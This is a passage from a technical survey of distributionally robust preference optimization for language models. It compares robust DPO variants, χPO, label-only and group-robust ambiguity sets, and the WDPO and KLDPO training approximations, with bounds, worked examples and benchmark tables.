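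*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius by checking how often the certificate holds. In a procurement problem, it recomputes the best decision at each candidate radius and selects a radius at which the robust objective covers the realised average cost in at least 90 per cent of validation batches. Recomputing matters because a larger radius also changes the decision, so coverage need not rise steadily with the radius. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee of this type. For a new case, the expected cost of the chosen decision stays below its robust value with probability at least 1 − α.

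Conformal guarantees assume that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any order of the cases would have been equally likely. In preference learning, each case would have to be an entire population. A developer could take comparisons from nine past populations that played no part in training, find for each the smallest radius at and above which the certificate holds, and use the largest of the nine. If the next population is exchangeable with those nine, this radius is large enough for it with probability at least 90 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes nineteen populations. Each population also needs enough comparisons to measure its average loss accurately. Exchangeability is a strong assumption here, because the tenth market a company enters usually differs systematically from the first nine. If the developer already has plenty of comparisons from the new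 population, it would be better to train on them.

### Conservatism and the comparison with χPO

Critics of worst-case methods object that the adversary can choose populations that will never exist, so the learner gives up real performance to guard against them. The last column of the loss table, where the robust policy learns nothing, is an example. The result of Fang and colleagues that robustness needn't slow learning answers a different complaint, because it applies to radii that shrink as the sample grows. When the radius is the size of a real shift, the objection stands, and the remedy is to restrict what the adversary may change.

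*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) faces the same criticism, but it guards against overoptimization, in which the policy drifts during training towards responses that the data barely cover and for which the learned reward is wrong. Its method, χPO, replaces $\log x$ in the DPO loss with $x+\log x$, where $x=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)$, and clips the resulting reward difference. The extra term adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows much faster than KL when the policy makes a rare response common.

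Their main theorem assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, that the policy class Π contains the optimum of the regularised problem and that the reward differences implied by its policies are at most $V_{\max}$. Let J(π) be the expected true reward of a policy. For any comparison policy π\* and a suitable β, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

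The coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$ measures how well the reference policy's responses cover those of $\pi^*$. It is 10 for a policy that always gives a response the reference gives one time in ten. The data need to cover only this one comparison policy, whereas the theorems for robust DPO require feature differences that vary in every direction under every distribution in the set. The χPO bound also applies directly to the reward of the policy's responses, rather than through the policy's parameters, and doesn't require log-linear policies.

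Huang and colleagues respond to the charge of conservatism by arguing that the χ² penalty is strict where it should be, because the divergence measures how well a reward model trained on the reference policy's responses carries over to another policy. They also construct a problem in which χPO's error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, while DPO's is at least of order $1/\log n$ for every β, because DPO overfits when β is small and stays too close to the reference policy when β is large. In a small summarization experiment with β = 0.005 and four passes over the data, χPO won 51.6 per cent of its comparisons and DPO won 0.5 per cent. At the conventional setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two were nearly level, at 56.5 and 55.8 per cent.

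The guarantee has drawbacks similar to those of robust DPO. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is 7.4 for rewards up to 1 and 22,000 for rewards up to 5, and the number of preference pairs needed grows with the square of this factor. The best β depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which is unknown, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. A β chosen without $C^{\pi^*}$ still gives a guarantee for all comparison policies at once, but the bound then contains $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. Choosing the radius in robust DPO poses much the same problem.

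In their 2025 version, Sahu and Wells say that their analysis recovers the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of χPO. The exponents are the same, but the two results compare the learned policy with different policies. Sahu and Wells compare it with the minimiser of the robust loss, $\theta^{\rm rob}$, so their result shows that the learned policy earns nearly as much reward as $\theta^{\rm rob}$. The χPO theorem compares the learned policy with any policy that the data cover, including the best such policy.

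χPO, for its part, offers no protection against a change of population. The reward in its theorem is the labellers' reward, averaged over the labellers' prompts. If the prompts stay the same and the users' reward for every response is within η of the labellers', the gap to π\* as the users see it is larger by at most 2η. In the pay-rise example the labellers favour the blunt reply by 0.85 and the users favour the careful one by 0.41, so η is at least 0.63. The allowance of 2η is then about 1.25, three times the reward that the users lose by getting the wrong reply.

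## Ambiguity sets restricted to labels or groups

The ambiguity sets so far let the adversary alter prompts, responses and labels together. Suppose now that it may alter only the labels. The prompts and responses then keep their distribution under $P^\circ$, and only the probability of each label, given the prompt and the responses, can change.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, justify restricting the ambiguity set to labels by arguing that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, whereas human judgements stay noisy however many are gathered. This argument doesn't address users who ask about different subjects from the labellers. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, have a better argument. They study decisions whose outcome depends on a context, and point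 out that the contexts in a new environment are often observable, so one can correct for a change in them directly. A developer can likewise look at users' prompts and reweight the training data to match. The developer can't tell from the prompts which of two responses the users would have preferred, so a worst case is needed for changes in preferences.

### Flipping one label at a time

Let the adversary move at most a share ρ of each observed label's probability to the opposite label. This is a total variation ball of radius ρ around the label. If it moves a share t, the expected loss on the pair is $(1-t)\ell_{\rm obs}+t\,\ell_{\rm opp}$, where $\ell_{\rm obs}$ is the loss under the observed label and $\ell_{\rm opp}$ the loss under the opposite one. This is a straight line in t, so the adversary picks t = ρ if the opposite label has the larger loss and t = 0 otherwise. The robust loss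 is therefore

$$\ell_{\rm rob}=(1-\rho)\,\ell_{\rm obs}+\rho\max\{\ell_{\rm obs},\ell_{\rm opp}\}=\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max\{m,0\}.$$

Here m is the margin, equal to βh if the labeller chose $a^1$ and −βh otherwise. The second form follows because $\ell_{\rm opp}=\ell_{\rm obs}+m$. For ρ below one half, the robust loss is smallest at a margin of $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, as *TPO* also shows. At ρ = 0.1 this margin is 2.2, whereas the ordinary DPO loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows.

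In the pay-rise example, ordinary DPO gives the blunt reply a 70 per cent chance of winning. The loss is then 0.357 on a label for the blunt reply and 1.204 on a label for the careful one. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss on a label for the blunt reply is 0.9 × 0.357 + 0.1 × 1.204 = 0.441. A label for the careful reply already has the larger loss, so its robust loss stays at 1.204. The average over the labellers is 0.7 × 0.441 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.670, against 0.611 without the adversary. This is the same average as if only 63 per cent of labellers preferred the blunt reply, because the adversary flips a tenth of the labels for it. The robust choice of βh is therefore log(0.63/0.37), or 0.53, instead of 0.85.

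The ambiguity set includes the actual users, 40 per cent of whom prefer the blunt reply, only if ρ is at least 3/7. The robust choice is then 0, as it was for the large KL set, so restricting the adversary to labels doesn't make learning easier when the majority preference is reversed.

Giving each pair its own budget makes the statistics easier, because the worst case for one pair doesn't depend on any other. The worst-case loss $L(\theta)$ is the average of $\ell_{\rm rob}$ under $P^\circ$, and $L_n(\theta)$ is the average of $\ell_{\rm rob}$ over the sample, so neither involves a dual variable. The robust loss lies between 0 and K and is no steeper in the score than the DPO loss, so the contraction argument gives the same uniform bound as for ordinary DPO, for every radius and any number of features. With 100,000 pairs and the usual settings (β = 0.1, B = 1, δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.0052.

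The parameter error improves too. The adversary can't change the covariance of the feature differences, so the coverage condition has to hold only under $P^\circ$. The penalty $\rho\max\{m,0\}$ is convex, so the robust loss curves upwards at least as much as the DPO loss. Let $g_n$ be the average gradient of the robust loss over the sample, taken at $\theta^{\rm rob}$, and let $\lambda_n$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance. Since $\hat\theta_n$ minimises $L_n$,

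$$0\ \ge\ L_n(\hat\theta_n)-L_n(\theta^{\rm rob})\ \ge\ g_n\cdot(\hat\theta_n-\theta^{\rm rob})+\frac{\gamma\lambda_n}{2}\|\hat\theta_n-\theta^{\rm rob}\|^2,$$

and hence $\|\hat\theta_n-\theta^{\rm rob}\|\le 2\|g_n\|/(\gamma\lambda_n)$. If $\theta^{\rm rob}$ lies inside the parameter ball, the expected gradient there is zero (at a margin of exactly 0, where the loss has a kink, one picks a suitable slope). Each pair's gradient has length at most 2β, so the mean of $\|g_n\|^2$ is at most $4\beta^2/n$. Once the sample is large enough for $\lambda_n$ to be close to λ, the squared parameter error is typically at most about

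$$\frac{16\beta^2}{\gamma^2\lambda^2 n}.$$

This is the fast rate, and it holds at a fixed radius, whereas the fast-rate theorems of Sahu and Wells hold only if the radius shrinks with n. The constants are still so large that keeping the reward error below 5 per cent of the range with 100 features takes about 1.7 billion pairs, compared with 27 trillion in the Wasserstein theorem of Xu and colleagues.

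However, the guarantee covers only changes in taste that are small on every prompt. Suppose that users agree with the labellers on everything except medical questions, which make up 5 per cent of prompts and on which users always prefer the response the labellers reject. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 over whole data points, the kind of set that *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses, contains these users' data distribution. The label-only set with the same radius doesn't, because it would need ρ = 1 on the medical prompts. A developer who foresees this problem could choose a different ρ for each subject, and the argument above would still hold.

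### Rankings of several responses

Many data sets rank four or more responses to the same prompt. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends the label-only set to such rankings. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. Each step randomly draws one of the remaining responses, with probabilities proportional to $e^{g_i}$, where $g_i$ is β times the policy's log-ratio for response i. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

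The adversary may move a share ρ of the observed ranking's probability to any other ranking, and the robust loss again has two parts:

$$\ell_{\rm rob}=(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\max_{\text{rankings}}\ell.$$

For k responses the maximum is over k! rankings, but Wu and colleagues show that sorting the responses by score, lowest first, gives the ranking with the largest loss. The loss is minus the sum of all the scores plus, for each stage, the logarithm of the total $e^{g_i}$ of the remaining responses. The sum of the scores doesn't depend on the order, and removing the low-scoring responses first makes the total at every stage as large as possible. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, for example, the ranking that agrees with the policy has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse ranking a loss of 3.72. At ρ = 0.1, the robust loss for the agreeing label is 1.02.

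For log-linear policies and fixed lists, Wu and colleagues prove that a stochastic subgradient method brings the robust loss within ε of its minimum in on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps. They call the batch size times the number of steps a sample complexity, but they define the loss on a fixed data set and the algorithm may draw the same list many times, so ten passes over 1,000 lists count as 10,000 samples. The theorem bounds the optimisation error but does not bound the difference between the data set's robust loss and the population's.

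It does become a statement about data if the algorithm uses each list only once, because every draw is then a fresh one from $P^\circ$ and gives an unbiased gradient for the population's worst-case loss. For pairs, the standard argument bounds the expected excess loss after a single pass from the reference policy by $4\beta B/\sqrt n$, or 0.0013 with 100,000 pairs, without needing a uniform bound. The gradient's unbiasedness depends on the separate budgets. When the adversary has one budget for the whole distribution, its best move against a small batch differs from its best move against the population. According to Wu and colleagues, the corresponding theorem in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* therefore gives a total of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ draws, since the batches must grow as ε shrinks.

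Wu and colleagues corrupted every training ranking by moving a lower-ranked response to first place. They measured the rank correlation between the policy's scores and the clean rankings of held-out responses. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.103 without robustness, 0.146 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.076 at ρ = 0.10. With clean training rankings, it was 0.362 without robustness and 0.347 at ρ = 0.05. The useful range of ρ was therefore narrow, and they list the need to tune it as a limitation.

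### Chi-squared sets around a preference probability

The total variation set treats a unanimous verdict and a close call alike if the data contain one label for each. Kim and colleagues instead start from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer $a^1$, and let the adversary choose any p with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

The left-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between the two label distributions. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at an end of the interval, $p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, cut off at 0 and 1. It is the end that shifts probability away from the response the policy favours. At ρ = 0.05, p can move by 0.11 from an even split, by 0.10 from the labellers' 70 per cent and by only 0.05 from a 95 per cent majority, so the method penalises confidence mostly where people disagree.

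With one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the interval shrinks to a point and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest obtaining q by averaging several annotators' votes, using a language model as judge or converting a reward model's scores. They also suggest replacing the labels 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05. With those values, the worst case at ρ = 0.05 for a policy that agrees with the label is p = 0.90, almost the same as in a total variation set with ρ = 0.1.

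Using few votes per pair causes an error that doesn't shrink as the number of pairs grows. The adversary's reach is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and the average of a few votes is too often exactly 0 or 1, where the reach is zero. If the true share is 0.7, the average reach is 46 per cent of its true value with two votes per pair, and 93 per cent with ten. The total variation loss avoids this error because it is centred on the observed label rather than on an unknown probability.

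Wang, Ren and colleagues study a harder version of the problem, with a KL ball around the unknown distribution of the outcome in each context. The dual variables therefore become functions of the context. Estimates of such functions usually converge more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, and plugging them in directly would make the estimated worst case converge more slowly too. The paper adds a correction term that removes the leading part of this error. It proves that, for a policy class of fixed complexity, the gap to the best robust policy is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and that no method can improve on this rate.

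### Conformal sets of reward differences

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out labels to determine the ambiguity set. It trains a pilot policy on some of the labelled pairs and uses the rest to measure how often the policy gives the actual label a low probability. For a new pair, this yields a set of plausible labels that excludes the actual label with probability at most $\varepsilon_y$. The set may contain one label, both or neither.

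They then turn this set into a range of reward differences, using a second error rate $\varepsilon_r$ larger than $\varepsilon_y$. A reward difference stays in the range if, under the Bradley-Terry model, it gives the labels outside the set a total probability of at most $\varepsilon_y/\varepsilon_r$. The true reward difference then falls outside the range for at most a fraction $\varepsilon_r$ of pairs, since otherwise labels would fall outside their sets at a rate above $\varepsilon_y$. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong by an average total variation distance of Δ, the bound on this fraction rises to $\varepsilon_r(1+\Delta/\varepsilon_y)$.

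When the set contains one label, the worst-case loss is exactly the total variation loss above, with $\rho=\varepsilon_y/\varepsilon_r$ and the plausible label in place of the observed one. When it contains both or neither, any reward difference is possible and the loss is smallest at the reference policy. If every pair were as divided as the pay-rise prompt, then with $\varepsilon_y=0.03$ each set would have to contain both labels, and the policy would learn nothing. In the pairwise version, a ratio $\rho$ of at least one half also makes the reference policy optimal on every pair. Liu and colleagues used a ratio of two thirds in their ranking experiments, with $\varepsilon_y=0.20$ and $\varepsilon_r=0.30$.

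The coverage guarantee holds in finite samples, but only on average over new pairs that are exchangeable with the calibration pairs, not for each prompt separately. It concerns the labellers' rewards, not those of users with other tastes. Another theorem bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the KL-regularised reward. For log-linear policies, the bound has a term of order $d/n_{\rm opt}$, where $n_{\rm opt}$ is the number of prompts with candidate responses but no labels, which are cheap to collect. The other terms reflect the limits of the policy class and the width of the ranges. Liu and colleagues also construct a pairwise problem in which, if the error rates and the calibration sample stay fixed, then with positive probability the shortfall stays above a fixed level however large $n_{\rm opt}$ becomes.

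### Known groups

A developer who knows which group each labeller belongs to can restrict the adversary in another way. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest of the groups' average DPO losses:

$$\min_\theta\max_{g}\ L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P_g}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The ambiguity set then contains every mixture of the group distributions $P_g$. The prompt includes the group's name, so the policy can answer different groups differently. The algorithm raises the weight of groups with high losses as it trains. Ramesh and colleagues prove that its error shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is again the number of optimisation steps, not the number of preference pairs.

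The statistical error depends on the size of each group. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between their entries, so it is enough to bound the deviation for each group and take a union bound over the m groups. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group g with $n_g$ pairs satisfies, for all policies at once,

$$|L_g(\theta)-L_{g,n}(\theta)|\ \le\ e_g=\frac{4\beta B}{\sqrt{n_g}}+K\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2n_g}}.$$

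If one group has 50,000 pairs and another has 500, then at the usual settings $e_g$ is 0.008 for the large group and 0.078 for the small one. When the adversary can choose group weights $w_g$ only from a given set, the error in the worst-case loss is at most the largest value of $\sum_g w_g e_g$ over that set. The table compares three cases, and its last column shows the effect of doubling the small group's data without changing the permitted weights.

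| Permitted mixtures | Largest weight on the small group | Error, 500 pairs | Error, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training mixture only | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Total variation distance up to 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Any mixture | 1 | 0.078 | 0.055 |

Another 500 pairs from the large group would make almost no difference. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) derives a bound with a similar weighted sum for policies learned from past decisions and their outcomes, and also recommends collecting more data from minority groups. Even when every mixture is possible, the small group doesn't always determine the error. If its estimated loss is 0.56 and the large group's is 0.68, the difference exceeds the sum of their margins, so the large group must have the higher loss. The estimate of the worst-group loss is then accurate to within 0.008.

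The hardest group need not be the smallest. Ramesh and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Results were worst for the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan in the order the paper lists the countries. Japan had the most data.

A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree. Suppose group A splits evenly on every comparison, while 70 per cent of group B prefer the blunt reply. No policy can bring A's loss below 0.693. B's loss is at most 0.693 for every βh between 0 and 1.8, so all these policies have the same worst-group loss. The coverage condition fails here because the adversary can put all its weight on A, whose data contain no information about how to answer B. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and offer a version that trades off worst-group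 against average performance.

Worst-group learning needs a group label for every training pair. It also needs one for every user, because the policy gets the group from the prompt. It doesn't cover changes within a group, and it covers a new group only if that group resembles a mixture of the old ones.

### Three levels at once

*TPO* also allows changes within groups. Its adversary can shift the group weights, move the prompts within each group and flip a share of each label, with a separate radius for each kind of change. The label part is the total variation loss described above. For prompts, the adversary perturbs the embedding, a vector that represents the text, at a transport cost proportional to the squared distance. This reintroduces a Wasserstein dual variable for each group, but the method fixes it in advance as a penalty, and the theorem applies to this fixed-penalty objective.

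The theorem bounds the parameter error at order $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so raising the small group from 500 to 50,000 pairs cuts the bound only by a factor of 3.2. With 100 features, a label radius of 0.05 and the best possible coverage constant, the bound for the 50,000/500 example is above 50, even without the term that contains an unspecified constant. Two policies in the class can't be more than 2 apart, so the bound is vacuous. The bound also takes the maximum over all groups even when the adversary can barely change their weights, whereas the table has a weighted sum. Because prompts can move, coverage must hold for the perturbed prompts and for every permitted group mixture, not just under $P^\circ$.

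The flexibility seems useful in practice. In a test that combined all three shifts on a model with half a billion parameters, worst-group accuracy was 76.4 per cent with DPO and 79.9 per cent with *TPO*. Most of the gain came from the prompt component, which reached 79.7 per cent alone, while the label and group components each did slightly worse than DPO on their own.

*TPO* keeps the response pairs fixed, and so do the other methods when they train on existing data. The policy's own responses may differ considerably from those in the data. Wu and colleagues also analyse a version in which the current policy generates the candidate responses during training and a ranking oracle orders them. The robust loss is then no longer convex, and they guarantee only a nearly stationary point instead of a nearly minimal loss. At such a point, small changes to the policy bring little improvement.

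## Training algorithms and what the experiments show

The theorems concern the policy that exactly minimises the empirical worst-case loss $L_n$. Nobody can compute that policy for a language model, because the Wasserstein adversary has too many possible substitutes to search and the loss isn't convex in the network's parameters. Xu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) therefore train with two approximations, WDPO for Wasserstein sets and KLDPO for KL sets.

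### A gradient penalty for Wasserstein sets

Suppose the adversary may shift each pair $z_i$ by a small vector $\delta_i$, as long as the average squared length of the shifts is at most $\rho^2$. To first order, the loss on the pair rises by $\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\cdot\delta_i$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the best shifts are proportional to the gradients, and that they raise the average loss by

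$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}.$$

WDPO adds this quantity to the ordinary DPO loss. Xu and colleagues justify the addition with an expansion by Gao and colleagues (2022). That expansion shows that for p = 2 and a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, the smallest penalised loss differs from the smallest worst-case loss by a term of order 1/n. But Xu and colleagues' own theorem on WDPO is for a fixed radius, so the neglected terms are of order $\rho^2$ and don't shrink with more data.

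Label flips are among those neglected terms, because a label can't move by a small amount and so has no gradient. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, a radius of $\rho$ allows a share $\rho^2$ of the labels to be flipped. At a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ this share is of order 1/n, which falls within the error term, but at a radius of 0.3 it is 9 per cent. Suppose a log-linear policy with β = 0.1 and B = 1 agrees with every label by the largest possible margin, 0.4. Flipping 9 per cent of the labels raises its average loss by 0.036, whereas the gradient penalty, with distance measured between feature differences, is 0.024. The penalty therefore leaves out label flips, which do more harm in this example than shifts in the features and are the change that corresponds to a change in taste.

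The implementation adds two more approximations. Text consists of discrete tokens, so Xu and colleagues differentiate with respect to the embeddings, the vectors into which the network first converts the tokens. A shifted embedding needn't correspond to any text. They also drop the square root, because each processor holds only a few pairs and the root of such a small average is noisy. The loss on one pair becomes

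$$\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho_0\,\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2.$$

They call this an upper bound because $\sqrt x<x$ for x above 1, but the inequality reverses below 1. In the log-linear example the squared gradient is 0.0064, so dropping the root cuts the penalty to about a twelfth of its size.

The version without the square root makes more sense as a Wasserstein dual with a fixed multiplier $\eta$. A small shift $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\nabla_z\ell\cdot\delta$ and adds a penalty of $\eta\|\delta\|^2$, so the largest net increase is $\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2/(4\eta)$. The per-pair penalty therefore corresponds to $\eta=1/(4\rho_0)$, which is 50 for the value $\rho_0=0.005$ used in some of the experiments. The resulting radius is about $2\rho_0$ times the root-mean-square gradient norm, so it changes during training, and $\rho_0$ itself isn't a radius.

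### Exponential weights for KL sets

KLDPO also fixes the dual variable instead of the radius. At a chosen temperature τ, it weights each pair $z_i$ in proportion to $e^{\ell(z_i;\theta)/\tau}$, as the adversary in the KL dual does, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Xu and colleagues first subtract the mean loss from each loss, but this does not change the normalised weights. If the weights are held constant during differentiation, the step follows the gradient of $\tau\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell(z_i;\theta)/\tau}$, which is the KL dual without its term τρ.

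The theorem on KLDPO instead fixes ρ and uses the best τ for each policy. For log-linear policies this difference is mild, because the dual objective is jointly convex in θ and τ. The minimiser at a fixed τ is therefore also the empirical robust solution for one particular radius, the KL divergence of the final weights from equal weights. The developer can calculate this radius only after training.

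The implied radius can change a lot during training. At the start all losses are equal, so the radius is 0 at any temperature. Later, if the losses have a small standard deviation s, the radius is about $s^2/(2\tau^2)$. With s = 0.05, that gives 0.125 at τ = 0.1 and 0.5 at τ = 0.05. The experiments on larger models also use τ = 0.005. At that temperature, a difference of 0.05 in loss changes a pair's relative weight by a factor of 22,000, and one or two pairs in a batch of 128 can receive most of the weight. These are the pairs whose labels contradict the policy most strongly, so they may include labelling mistakes.

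### Why small batches understate the worst case

Language-model training uses minibatches, small random samples of the data that each determine one step. The average loss of a minibatch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss of the data set. But the worst-case loss of a minibatch is on average lower than that of the data set, for the same reason that $L_n$ is on average lower than $L$. If a minibatch contains only one pair, an adversary that can only reweight the minibatch cannot change the loss, so robust training at any radius is the same as ordinary training.

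For example, suppose harmful pairs are a small share of the data, a policy has a loss of 1 on them and 0 on the rest, and the adversary can reweight pairs within a total variation distance of 0.1. On the whole data set, the adversary moves a tenth of the weight from harmless to harmful pairs. In a batch without harmful pairs, it can't raise the loss. The table gives the average worst-case loss over random batches.

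| Batch size | 10 per cent of pairs harmful | 1 per cent of pairs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.018 |
| 64 | 0.200 | 0.057 |
| 128 | 0.200 | 0.082 |
| Whole data set | 0.200 | 0.110 |

Levy and colleagues (2020) developed bounds on this bias for χ² sets. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* extends their argument to total variation sets, where the bias for a batch of b pairs is at most of order $\sqrt{\log b/b}$. To bring the worst-case DPO loss of a log-linear policy within order ε of its minimum, the theorem requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, with a batch size that satisfies

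$$\frac{b}{\log b}\ \ge\ O\!\left(\frac{\beta^2(2B+J)^2(1+2\rho)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here J is the largest log-ratio between the reference policy's probabilities for two responses. The total is about $1/\varepsilon^4$ draws, up to logarithmic factors. If the unspecified constants are set to 1, with β = 0.1, B = 1, J = 2 and ρ = 0.1, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with batches of about 23,000 pairs, or 230 million draws. For a batch of 128, the size Xu and colleagues used for their larger models, the same formula allows a bias of 0.09. At these settings, the most any policy could improve on the reference is 0.18, twice that bias.

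As in the theorem on robust ranking, the algorithm may draw the same comparison many times, so these counts measure computation, not human judgements. If every draw were a new comparison, the theorem would apply to the population, but it would need $1/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons, far more than the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ that a uniform bound requires for exact minimisation.

At a fixed temperature, KL training could avoid the bias, because the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ has the same minimiser as its logarithm and a minibatch estimates that average without bias. Using the weights $e^{(\ell-c)/\tau}$ with the same constant c in every batch would be enough, although these weights would vary enormously at a low temperature. KLDPO has the bias because it normalises the weights within each batch. Xu and colleagues reduce the noise by collecting the losses from all processors before computing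 the weights. WDPO's per-pair penalty avoids the bias because it is an ordinary average.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* also analyses training in which the policy generates its own responses and a learned reward model scores them. Each step follows a natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. By the theorem, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps are enough, but each step needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples. The theorem assumes that the current policy overlaps with the optimal one, every prompt has at least some minimum probability, and the adversary gives every prompt in a batch a weight of at least $q_{\min}>0$.

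The assumption that all weights are positive conflicts with the ambiguity set. A total variation adversary takes weight first from the prompts on which the policy does best. Each prompt starts with weight 1/b, so the best prompt's weight falls to 0 once ρ is at least 1/b. At ρ = 0.1, this happens in every batch of ten or more prompts with different values. The theorem then gives no finite batch size, because the required size contains the factor $1/q_{\min}^2$. The experiments instead use a reweighted version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training language models on a reward.

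### Artificial changes in taste

The most controlled experiment of Xu and colleagues uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to complete short texts. A classifier scores each completion for anger and fear on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the reward

$$r_\alpha=\alpha\cdot\text{anger}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{fear}$$

at α = 0.1, so that the simulated labellers mostly want fear. At test time α takes other values. Xu and colleagues report that DPO does best near the training value and gets much worse as the preference moves towards anger, while WDPO and KLDPO stay stable over the whole range.

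This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. For a trained policy whose completions have average scores A for anger and F for fear, the average reward is αA + (1 − α)F. That is a straight line in α, whatever the training method. DPO's decline means that its texts are more fearful than angry, as the labels demanded. A flat line means that A and F are equal, which could also be true of a model without any preference training. Protection against every α between 0 and 1 depends on the smaller of A and F, so the useful comparison is between that number for the robust policy and for the reference. (A second version of the test uses the product $\text{anger}^\alpha\cdot\text{fear}^{1-\alpha}$ as the reward, for which the curve isn't straight.)

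Xu and colleagues next trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model using ArmoRM, a reward model that gives 19 scores. They based the labels on an equal mixture of two scores, such as correctness and helpfulness, and tested on five individual scores. They report that both robust methods beat DPO on all five in every setting, including on scores that were part of the training mixture. In theory, robust training should perform worse when the population stays the same, in exchange for protection when it changes. The improvement in both cases suggests that the robust methods also regularise better, or that DPO overfitted.

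Sahu and Wells repeated both experiments with their own code. In the emotion test, they collected 64 fresh pairs in each of 40 rounds and evaluated the policies on 64 held-out prompts. WDPO and KLDPO improved only modestly on DPO, while robust versions of REBEL, which fits reward differences by squared loss, brought larger improvements. The comparison isn't quite even, because REBEL learns from the numerical difference between two scores, whereas DPO gets a single random label for the same pair. These labels contain much less information, since the scores lie between 0 and 1 and even the largest possible difference gives the better text only a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

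### Benchmarks and human comparisons

For a larger test, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt in the HelpSteer2 data set, scored them with ArmoRM and made a preference pair from the best and the worst. They then evaluated LLaMA models of three sizes on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The table shows the results for the two larger sizes, without error bars because the paper reports none. There is no WDPO result at eight billion parameters because WDPO computes two gradients per step, which required too much computation.

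| Benchmark | DPO, 3B | WDPO, 3B | KLDPO, 3B | DPO, 8B | KLDPO, 8B, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, 8B, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH (hard mathematics) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPQA (expert-level questions) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
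| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's advantage at eight billion parameters comes from instruction following and mathematics. Its average on the other four benchmarks is slightly below DPO's because of a drop of about 0.1 on MuSR. The mathematics advantage probably reflects damage done by DPO, since after DPO the eight-billion-parameter model scores lower (0.03) than the one-billion-parameter model (0.08). The comparison omits the models' scores before preference training, so it is unclear whether KLDPO improved their mathematics or only preserved more of it. The differences are smaller at one billion parameters, where KLDPO at τ = 0.05 scores 0.56 on IFEval, compared with 0.48 for DPO, and 0.32 on MuSR, compared with 0.35.

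Sahu and Wells added a test on human judgements, training on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM labels and evaluating on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF. They counted a comparison as a win if training raised the probability of the response people chose relative to the one they rejected.

| Method | Wins, 1B (per cent) | Wins, 8B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
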